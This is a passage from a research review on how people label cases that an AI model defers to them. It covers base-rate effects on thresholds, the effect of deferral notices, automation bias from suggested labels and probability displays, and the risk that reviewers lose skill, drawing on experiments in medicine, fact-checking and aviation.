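Experts in the blast-cell experiment shifted less than novices when they got feedback. But experts who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year shifted about as reliably as those who reviewed fewer than 500, though each group had only nine people. Wolfe found no sign that medical training changed the carry-over between blocks, although only one participant was a dermatologist. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Experience may reduce the shift on some tasks, but relying on it would be unwise.

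### What this predicts for each kind of queue

The table shows the shift in threshold that these findings predict for an annotator who moves from a full stream with 5% violations to each kind of queue. "Stricter" means that she marks fewer borderline posts than before, and "looser" means that she marks more.

| Queue | Base rate | Prediction without feedback | Prediction with feedback on each case | Closest test |
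|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain middle band | 5% → 17% | Stricter or no change | Looser | No direct test |
| All but the confident negatives | 5% → 35% | Stricter or no change | Looser | Without feedback, dots became stricter (Levari and colleagues, 6% → 50%) and blast cells did not change (Lyu and colleagues, 20% → 50%). With feedback, people were looser at 50% than at 20% (Wolfe) |
| Only the flagged posts | 5% → 97% | Stricter or no change | Looser | With 90% fakes, people called more IDs fake, especially with feedback (Weatherford and colleagues) |

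The predictions depend on the base rate rising. In the simulation of German mammograms, the base rate barely changed, so it would give those radiologists no reason to shift their thresholds. If a middle band had a lower proportion of positives than the full stream, each prediction would reverse.

The experiments most closely match the second kind of queue, such as a mammography list without the plainly normal exams. But the researchers raised the base rate by showing more positives and fewer negatives of every sort, while automation removes only the easiest negatives. Annotators in the middle band lose the clear cases at both ends. Levari and colleagues kept some very blue and some very purple dots throughout, which may have helped students remember what the two categories looked like. Without such examples, annotators' thresholds might drift further, or might move less because no extreme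 case makes a borderline one look mild or severe by comparison.

Few annotators will get feedback on every case because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, a team that already had the right answers would not need people to do the task. A weekly accuracy score is more realistic, but Caruso and colleagues found no detectable effect of summaries given after each block of trials, though they had only six estimates, all from one publication. Some annotators may get feedback only on certain cases. For example, if TikTok's annotators learned the results of votes on their disagreements with the model, they would still never learn about errors they shared with the model. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues described the effects of intermittent feedback as unknown, and a field experiment on DiagnosUs has tested one version of it by varying the mix of feedback cases.

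## How raters judge when told that the machine has passed

Raters who work on a deferred queue usually know that a model has already examined each case without deciding it. That knowledge could change their answers even if the mix of cases stayed the same. To isolate this effect, researchers give people the same cases with and without a notice that the machine has passed. The few such experiments have had mixed results. The notice helped online participants spot animals but made no measurable difference when people sorted distorted photographs. Among hospital clinicians, it was associated with more missed treatments.

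### Animals in the Serengeti

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 online participants 80 pictures each from the Serengeti cameras and asked whether an animal was present. The model would have deferred all 80. Half contained an animal, and the researchers balanced the set so that the model's prediction was right half the time. For 20 pictures, participants saw no message about the model. For another 20 they read that it had deferred, for another 20 its prediction, and for the remaining 20 both. Each picture appeared with different messages for different people, so the pictures cannot explain the differences in accuracy.

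| | No mention of deferral | "AI model deferred" |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction shown | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

The bottom row is calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues published for pairs of conditions. Guessing would score 50%, so these pictures were very hard. The notice added 3.5 points when it appeared alone and about 2.5 when it appeared with a prediction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

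Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions reduced it more than right ones raised it. Wrong predictions cut accuracy from 50.6% to 41.9%, while right ones raised it by only 5.1 points. On pictures shown without any message, participants' answers matched the model's about 70% of the time when it was right and 45% when it was wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers. At these rates, showing predictions would improve accuracy only if the model was right on more than 63% of the pictures it deferred, and it was right on 57.7%.

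The reason the notice helped is less clear. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took it as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they did not time the answers and so could not check. The notice might instead have shifted people's thresholds for reporting an animal, for example by making them suspect a hidden one. The published results don't separate misses from false alarms, but the size of the gain is some evidence. A rater with a d′ of about 0.6 gets 61.9% right if her threshold is at the midpoint. With the same d′, she would get 58.4% right if her threshold were about 0.84 above the midpoint, where she would detect only three in ten animals. A shift in threshold could therefore explain the whole gain only if it was very large, so it is more likely that participants looked more carefully.

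Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such gain. Their 196 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear and boat. Two groups worked on images that a model had passed to people, but only one group knew this. The informed group got 84.5% right and the uninformed group 83.7%.

The result may differ partly because this model passed on images it expected people to be good at. A third group, which worked on a random sample, got only 67.1% right. People told that the model has passed have little reason to try harder if the images then turn out to be easy. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, the true effect of the notice could range from roughly three points worse to five points better, which includes the gain in the Serengeti experiment.

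### Clinicians and hidden predictions

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on cases of acute respiratory failure. For each case, the clinicians read a summary with laboratory results and a chest X-ray, rated from 0 to 100 how likely each of three common causes was (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three causes, or none.

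Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with software that scored each cause. The software showed every score to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it hid some scores and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers had chosen which scores to hide by comparing the software's predictions with the true diagnoses. Of the 135 predictions, the 28 they hid were right 10% of the time on average, and the 107 that both groups saw were right 91% of the time.

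The table covers only the conditions behind those 28 predictions. The false-positive rate is the share of absent conditions that clinicians diagnosed or treated, and the false-negative rate for diagnosis is the share of present conditions they missed.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 27% | 43% | 21% |
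| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment: accuracy | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Treatment: false positives | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy in diagnosis but only about half of it in treatment. The good predictions still raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on the other conditions from 80% to 86% in both groups.

However, the kinds of mistakes changed. Clinicians missed more diagnoses after the notice than without any AI (46% compared with 39%), a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was statistically significant.

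In signal detection terms, the change in diagnosis looks like a stricter threshold. The rates in the table correspond to a d′ of 0.89 without AI and 0.91 with the notice, while the criterion rises from 0.17 to 0.35. For treatment, by contrast, clinicians missed more patients who needed it without giving fewer unnecessary treatments, so they had become somewhat worse at telling which patients needed treatment. Both readings are rough because the estimates are imprecise. The 21% false-positive rate, for example, has a confidence interval of 10% to 37%.

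Another weakness of the comparison with unaided work is that every clinician judged the three patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the later errors. But clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the wrong predictions or the notice, so the evidence that hiding the predictions helped is stronger than the evidence that the notice itself caused misses.

A revised analysis of the same data compares the 78 clinicians who had used AI in their practice with the 181 who had not. The estimates for diagnosis are:

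| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI before: accuracy | 64% | 55% | 64% |
| Used AI before: false positives | 25% | 44% | 18% |
| Used AI before: false negatives | 40% | 39% | 45% |
| Never used AI: accuracy | 65% | 55% | 62% |
| Never used AI: false positives | 27% | 42% | 24% |
| Never used AI: false negatives | 39% | 46% | 47% |

After the notice, missed diagnoses rose by five points among clinicians with experience using AI and by eight among those without. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so this gap is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so something other than AI use might explain any real difference.

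Length of medical training seemed to matter more when the software displayed wrong predictions. Diagnostic accuracy among physician assistants and nurse practitioners fell from 72% to 51%, but was 66% in the group with hidden predictions. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59%, and was 63% with hidden predictions. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance because the groups were too small.

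### What people may read into the notice

Clinicians may have taken the software's deferral to mean that the patient probably didn't have the condition. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by having clinicians in the deferral group pick the correct meaning of the notice from three options before continuing. One of the wrong options was that the software did not believe the patient had the condition. Clinicians who passed this check may still have read the deferral that way when they judged the patients, which would produce the stricter threshold in diagnosis.

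If clinicians did read the notice that way, they drew the wrong conclusion. Close to half of the hidden predictions concerned a condition that the patient had, compared with about a third of all 135, so the odds that the condition was present were roughly twice as high for a hidden prediction. The clinicians' threshold shifted as if they had multiplied the odds by about 0.85 instead. They could not have known the true figure, because nobody told them how often the conditions in hidden predictions were present.

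The same mistake could be harmful in a real queue. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The condition was four to five times as common in the queue as in the full stream, so a radiologist who took deferral as a mild sign of health would require more evidence before diagnosing a collapsed lung when she should require less.

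Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible predictions drew attention away from the hidden ones. If the software displays a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. The Serengeti experiment asked only one question about each picture, so this could not have happened there. It could happen in content moderation if a model determined whether a post was spam and a person then had to decide whether it was also harassment.

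Extra effort is harder to assess, because researchers have used it to explain opposite results. Bondi and colleagues think that participants did better because they concentrated. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have done worse because the notice pushed them into slow, analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder after the notice, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 with wrong predictions shown. But the group that saw the notice took a median of 20 minutes to complete the survey, one minute more than the other group, and had an extra comprehension question to answer. These times show little sign of much slower thinking, although a total for nine patients could include extra time spent on a few hidden predictions.

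Participants might also have changed their estimate of how common positives were. They are unlikely to have learned this from the cases themselves. The Serengeti experiment used equal numbers of empty and occupied pictures, randomly allocated across the four messages, and each clinician in the other study saw only three patients with predictions that the software could hide. The notice could still have changed what participants assumed about deferred cases, but neither team asked them about this.

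Pesenti and colleagues found that expectations about the mix can matter over a longer run. They asked 226 people each to sort 150 galaxies that a model had deferred into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people got an even mix, and others got far more of one class. The second group was less accurate on the more common class, whichever it was. Exploratory analyses suggest that they expected a more even split and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. The effect is in the same direction as in the small experiment where students became less willing to call a dot blue once blue dots were common. However, the study is evidence about the mix in a deferred queue and provides little evidence about the effect of the notice.

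Of these explanations, the idea that clinicians took the lack of an answer from the machine to mean "probably not" best fits their diagnoses, but it does not explain their treatment decisions. More careful looking is still the most plausible reason for the gain in the Serengeti experiment.

### From a notice on some cases to a whole queue

In both main experiments, the notice appeared on only some cases. The clinicians saw deferred conditions next to ones that the software had scored, often for the same patient. The Serengeti participants saw only deferred pictures, but nobody told them so, and the notice appeared on half. An annotator whose queue contains only deferred posts gets no such contrast. If the notice works by showing people which cases need more care, it may stop working when every case carries it. Hemmer and colleagues came closer to that situation, since their informed group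 had to label only deferred images, and they found no clear effect. Their participants labelled only 20 images each, in about ten minutes. The Serengeti survey took 20 to 30 minutes, so none of these experiments can show how people respond to the notice after a month.

The clinical study also tested deferral under unusually favourable conditions. A confidence cut-off misses confident errors and could not select a group of predictions in which nine in ten are wrong. A working system would still show some of those errors and would hide many predictions that would have helped.

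When an AI gives no advice on one case, that can also affect how people treat its advice on the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser displayed "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random. Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the recommended option 53% of the time if the adviser had sometimes given no advice, and 38% of the time if it had always given advice. The rates for everyone else were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

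The self-rated experts also reported less mental burden when the adviser was sometimes silent, which does not suggest that silence made them work harder. But the comparison group had received two recommendations to choose a particular option even if they had already picked an equally good one, and that needless advice may have put some of the experts off. The result matters for labelling mainly where a system shows suggestions on some cases and withholds them on others. A team using such a system would miss part of the effect of deferral if it measured only the deferred cases.

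## How suggested labels pull raters' judgements

A model has usually made a best guess before it passes a case to an annotator, and some labelling tools show that guess as a suggested label. These suggestions are wrong much more often than the model's labels on cases it handles without an annotator. In experiments, people who saw the model's verdict and reasoning tended to repeat its mistakes. Showing them only the evidence was safer, but it stopped helping once raters had more practice.

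### Trusting the filter and trusting the suggestion

The classic experiments on automation complacency come from aviation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch for the failures of an automated monitoring system. When this was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in the automation's reliability. They became complacent only when they had other work at the same time.

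Unlike the people in the aviation experiments, an annotator on a deferred queue usually has one task at a time. She also doesn't check the posts that the model settled, so she cannot overlook its errors there. The quality staff who re-check a sample of TikTok's automatic labels are closer to the experiments' participants. But an annotator who trusts the machine might still assume that the filter has already removed anything serious and look less hard at what is left. She might also accept a label that the tool suggests without forming her own view.

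Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether annotators trust the filter too much, but they have studied suggested labels far more, often in breast screening. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong AI suggestions affected radiologists with different amounts of experience. Even very experienced radiologists were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. However, Diagnostic Imaging reported that the study did not include a comparison with reading without AI, so it cannot show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

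AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that also tracked readers' eye movements. When the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram showed no cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at these cases. Wrong suggestions may therefore cause some errors by making readers search less, which makes automation bias hard to separate from complacency. Both studies concern ordinary AI-assisted reading, where the AI is usually right, so they may overstate how far people would follow a model that has just abstained.

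### Ten displays beside the same deferred sentences

An experiment at Google DeepMind is much closer to a deferred labelling queue. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to real users and asked both people and an AI whether each sentence was accurate. They took the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers as the correct judgement.

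The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 60% of those runs called a sentence accurate and 40% called it inaccurate, the confidence was 0.6.

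In the first wave, 475 online workers rated the sentences without help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Each sentence had 5.5 raters on average, and taking their majority vote raised human accuracy to 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest (0.62 or below), it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using the human labels for those sentences raised the accuracy of the whole system to 89.3%.

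The 71.3% must be the accuracy of majority votes, because the whole system used them and the figures only add up that way. People corrected a net 30 of the 280 sentences, which is 1.6% of 1,918. One annotator working alone on this queue would help less. The gain may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured the gain on the same sentences.

For the second wave, Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups from the same pool of workers to rate only the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. One group worked unaided. Each of the other nine saw a different part of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 least certain sentences for the unaided group and five of the other nine groups.

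| What raters saw | Accuracy | Effect where the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | (baseline) |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | about 68% | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Much less accurate |
| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change |

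The 68% is calculated from the published regression. The other four displays did slightly better than no assistance, but the differences could be due to chance.

Only the display with quotations and no verdict improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.023). But with nine displays tested, at least one would reach that level roughly one time in six even if none had any effect. In a follow-up with the same display, the whole system reached 91.3% accuracy, but people from the earlier waves could take part, so practice may explain some of that result.

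The losses where the AI was wrong are easier to trust because the estimated effects were large. Unaided raters were right on 61.4% of the sentences that the AI misjudged. The regression implies that raters who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict were right on only about 42% of them. These raters still averaged 69.8% overall, so they must have been right on about 88% of the sentences where the AI was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters. Raters followed the AI in both cases, and the gains slightly outweighed the losses. At these rates, the display would lower accuracy if the AI were right on fewer than about 54% of the deferred sentences.

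The second wave is not clear evidence of automation bias, because no display with a verdict reduced overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues describe the lower accuracy on the AI's mistakes as over-reliance, but anyone who gives weight to advice that is right 60% of the time will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and may still benefit overall.

A bonus for accuracy did not stop the AI from misleading raters. In a related experiment, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences. This suggests that paying annotators for accuracy won't reliably protect them from a persuasive wrong answer.

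### What practice does to the comparison

By the third wave, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of the full set, up 7.6 points from the first. Raters shown the quotations no longer had a significant advantage. The most leading display, which added a verdict, reasoning and a confidence score, lowered raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is clearer evidence of automation bias, since the raters would have done better on their own.

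The display may have become harmful because the raters had improved and the AI had not. When people are right 67% of the time, following an adviser who is right 60% of the time does little harm to their accuracy, particularly if the two make different mistakes. When people are right 74% of the time, following the same adviser does more harm. A labelling team could therefore test a suggestion tool on new annotators, find it harmless, and still be using it a year later when it has begun to lower accuracy.

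The same data allow a rare comparison between raters who saw only low-confidence cases and raters who saw everything. Unaided raters in the second wave saw only the 280 sentences below the 0.75 confidence cut-off and labelled 67.3% of them correctly. Unaided raters in the third wave saw the full set and labelled 74.1% of the same 280 correctly. Seeing only low-confidence sentences may have caused this gap of nearly seven percentage points.

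However, time and practice could explain the whole gap between the second and third waves. Raters saw the full set in both the first and third waves, and their accuracy still rose by 7.6 points, which is more than that gap. The first wave would be a fairer comparison, but the only published figure for its raters on the 280 sentences is the majority vote's accuracy, 71.3%. On the full set, the majority vote was 5.5 points more accurate than individual raters. If the difference was about the same on these sentences, individual raters in the first wave were right about 66% of the time, close to the 67.3% in the second.

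This rough estimate gives no sign that a low-confidence queue immediately made people less accurate. It could miss a small drop in accuracy, because some second-wave raters had practised in the first wave. Fewer than half of the 611 sentences in their queue were also among the 280 hardest, and people took part for a few hours at most. A cleaner test would randomly assign raters to one queue or the other in the same week and score them on the sentences that appeared in both.

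### When people are weaker than the model on its hardest cases

Deferral helped in the DeepMind study because people were better than the AI where it was unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a much less favourable pattern. More than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 1,886 questions drawn from nine sources, which covered specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception.

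On the 952 questions used for the final test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of participants 49.9%. The best way of routing questions between them reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. The study was far too small for such a gain to be distinguished from chance.

People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have produced an accuracy of about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor way to identify these questions. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

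Xu and colleagues tested suggestions on the questions where the model was least confident. On the 122 such questions in the final test, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unaided participants 28.4%, so a simple confidence cut-off would have given participants questions that they answered less accurately than the model. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, which is less than one question better than the model.

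Participants improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but there is little sign that participants abandoned better judgements of their own, because they did not become less accurate on the model's errors. They mainly failed to catch those errors. Some also fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct, so offering two candidates may weaken the pull of a suggested label less than designers hope.

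In another condition, the model broke each question into smaller parts and gave people the parts where its confidence was low. This helped with questions about long texts but not with questions about deception. If a conversation was about gardening, for example, the parts were about gardening, and none covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Assistance can mislead annotators without suggesting a label if it directs their attention to the wrong question.

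Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, and experts might have added more on the specialist questions. The contrast with the DeepMind study still matters for any deferred queue. If annotators are better than the model on the cases it defers, suggestions could reduce that advantage. Annotators who are worse than the model may do best by copying its suggestion, but then there is little reason to involve them.

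### Showing a probability instead of a verdict

A suggestion can also be a number. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied people who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia. GPT-4o produced the estimates, and the researchers adjusted them so that about 70% of the statements marked "70%" were true.

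The method depends on one curve, V(x), which is the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the probability x. If the AI decided alone, it would choose the likelier answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule for dividing the work is then:

give the statement to a person if V(x) > max(x, 1 − x); otherwise let the AI decide.

Agarwal and colleagues call V a "sufficient statistic" because designers can use it to predict the accuracy of many arrangements without knowing why people respond as they do. To estimate V, they had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability, x. At x = 0.5, where following the AI was no better than guessing, people were right 62% of the time. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to give people the statements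 in between, about 45% of the total.

A second experiment compared five arrangements, with eight statements per person in each. The table shows four of the arrangements and the AI's accuracy on its own.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
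| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

Showing the probability helped a lot when people judged every statement. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing the probability added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A probability such as 55% gives an annotator little help in choosing an answer. This suggests that a team could leave the probability out of a deferred queue with almost no loss.

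The experiment also found something like complacency. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put its chance of being true at 100% than when it put the chance at 50%. But in a deferral system, people don't see the confident cases. Displaying the probability shortened the time by seven seconds on statements above 75%, but by only about one second on those between 25% and 75%, a difference that may be chance. In this respect deferral may protect annotators' effort, as long as the display does not make an uncertain guess look like a firm answer.

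Participants generally gave the AI too little weight, which seems to contradict the over-reliance found in the DeepMind study. Agarwal and colleagues trace most of the problem to people's excessive trust in their own research. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In their model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave the AI would add only 0.1.

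Both findings can be right because the two studies used different standards. Jain and colleagues looked at whether raters did worse where the AI was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues compared people with an ideal judge who combines all the information correctly. The displays also differed. A rater who sees a verdict of "Accurate" with a supporting argument has an answer and a reason to accept it, while a rater who sees only a probability has to work out both.

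Participants in the MIT experiment learned the correct answer after every statement. When they received only the middle band and no individual probabilities, they also knew that 57% of the statements in it were true. Annotators rarely get either kind of help.

Predicting other arrangements from V also assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability, and not on how the designer selected the rest of the queue. Most deferral systems rely on a similar assumption. The predictions were accurate to within 1.6 points, which supports the method for short sessions. The error was largest when people judged everything without seeing the AI's estimates, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. Eight statements per arrangement cannot show whether V would keep its shape after people had worked on the middle band for a month.

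Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to predict what would happen with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Most of these statements would lie near the edges of the middle band, where people have little advantage over the AI. The researchers based the prediction on how people responded to a weaker model in 2024, and assumed that people would respond to the new one in the same way.

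### Labels that are already filled in

An annotator can accept a pre-filled label by doing nothing, but has to act to change it. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) tested such labels in a small pilot using surveillance-style footage. Eighteen university volunteers marked when events began and ended, named them, and classified them as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five clips from scratch and five on which a model had already marked and labelled the events, for 180 sessions in total.

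The pre-filled labels cut the average time per clip by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 means identical labels. Most of this increase seems to come from timing, since the spread in the end times annotators gave for the same event fell by about two-fifths, while the variety of event names hardly changed. Variety in the normal or abnormal labels fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60.

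Annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabelled about half, but they never deleted one. They may have corrected the details of the model's list of events without asking whether each event belonged on it. In content moderation, an annotator might similarly change a pre-filled label from "hate speech" to "harassment" on a post that she would have passed as harmless if the form had been blank.

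Assisted and unassisted labels matched the annotators' consensus about equally well. This is only weak evidence that the suggestions did not affect people's judgement, because the consensus for each clip included the labels being evaluated. If the suggestions had shifted several annotators' labels in the same direction, they would have shifted the consensus too. The study had no independent set of correct answers, so it cannot show whether the extra agreement made the labels more accurate.

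The clips were ambiguous, like many deferred cases, but the researchers did not select them by the model's confidence. The volunteers also labelled only ten clips each, too few to show whether they would have edited less as the work became routine. A team that started pre-filling labels in a deferred queue could see faster work and a higher kappa within days, and both would look like improvements even if annotators were copying the same mistakes.

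## Whether people lose skill when the machine takes the easy cases

An annotator on a deferred queue still makes unaided judgements all day, so it isn't obvious that she would lose any skill. Nobody seems to have tested annotators' ability before and after months of such work. The nearest evidence, from pilots and from doctors who look for growths in the bowel, is mixed. After doctors in Poland began using AI on some days, they found fewer growths when they worked without it, but a later trial in Norway found no clear change after doctors stopped using AI.

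### Three routes to lower skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation erodes the skill of operators in industrial plants, whose designers automated what they could and left people the rest. An operator who mostly watches gets out of practice, and then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Deferral divides labelling work in a similar way. The paper suggests several ways for skill to suffer, and each would look different in a labelling team.

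One way annotators might lose skill is through lack of practice. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An annotator who has not seen a blatant fake giveaway for a year might forget the rule that covers it. She would then get worse at the kinds of post the model handles, but not at the kinds it defers. How much practice she loses also depends on staffing. If a cut in labour like TikTok's means fewer annotators working full days, each judges as many videos as before, but if the same annotators now spend only an hour a day on the task, each gets far less practice.

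Annotators might also need the easy cases as a reference for what is normal. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Clearly harmless posts may give annotators a similar feel for ordinary content. If so, annotators who stopped seeing them would have a lower d′ on the deferred posts, probably within days or weeks, and mixing a few clear posts into the queue should restore it.

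New recruits may never learn the basics. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In a labelling team, recruits who started on the deferred queue would level off at a lower skill level than colleagues who had started on the full stream. The team's average would fall as those colleagues left, even though no individual had got worse. A manager who compared annotators only with their own past results would miss the decline.

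Bainbridge also argued that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of practice at thinking about the plant, so the operators who need the most training are those whose systems are reliable and rarely require intervention. By the same reasoning, an annotator who judges hundreds of deferred posts a day should lose less skill than one who judges five.

### What pilots keep and what they forget

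Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in a real flight.

The 16 pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. When they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots how to steer, they missed 1 of 48 course assignments and 7 of 48 speed assignments, compared with 0 and 4 on autopilot. Yet only two said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

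The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error. Nearly all of them noticed when an instrument failed, but about a third did not check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the others in the cockpit. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

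Labelling is more like navigation than steering, because annotators must remember rules and work out which one applies. The results therefore suggest that annotators would first forget the parts of a long guideline they seldom use. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost.

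Pilots whose thoughts drifted from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by following what the computer does. An annotator cannot do this with the posts the model settles, because she never sees them.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Annotators would similarly forget how to handle work that the machine had taken over completely, because they would no longer practice it.

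### Fewer growths found in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 performed without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the change. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop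 of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

However, the patients in the two periods may have differed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age group and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so other differences could remain.

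The results from days with AI also suggest that something lowered detection on all days. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before doctors had any AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. With a gain of that size and no other change, the rate on AI days would have been about 36%. Either the AI helped much less than usual, or detection was lower on all days, perhaps because patients had fewer adenomas or doctors had become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

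Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. The true increase in work was probably smaller, because the figures exclude the screening colonoscopies that the centres had stopped doing.

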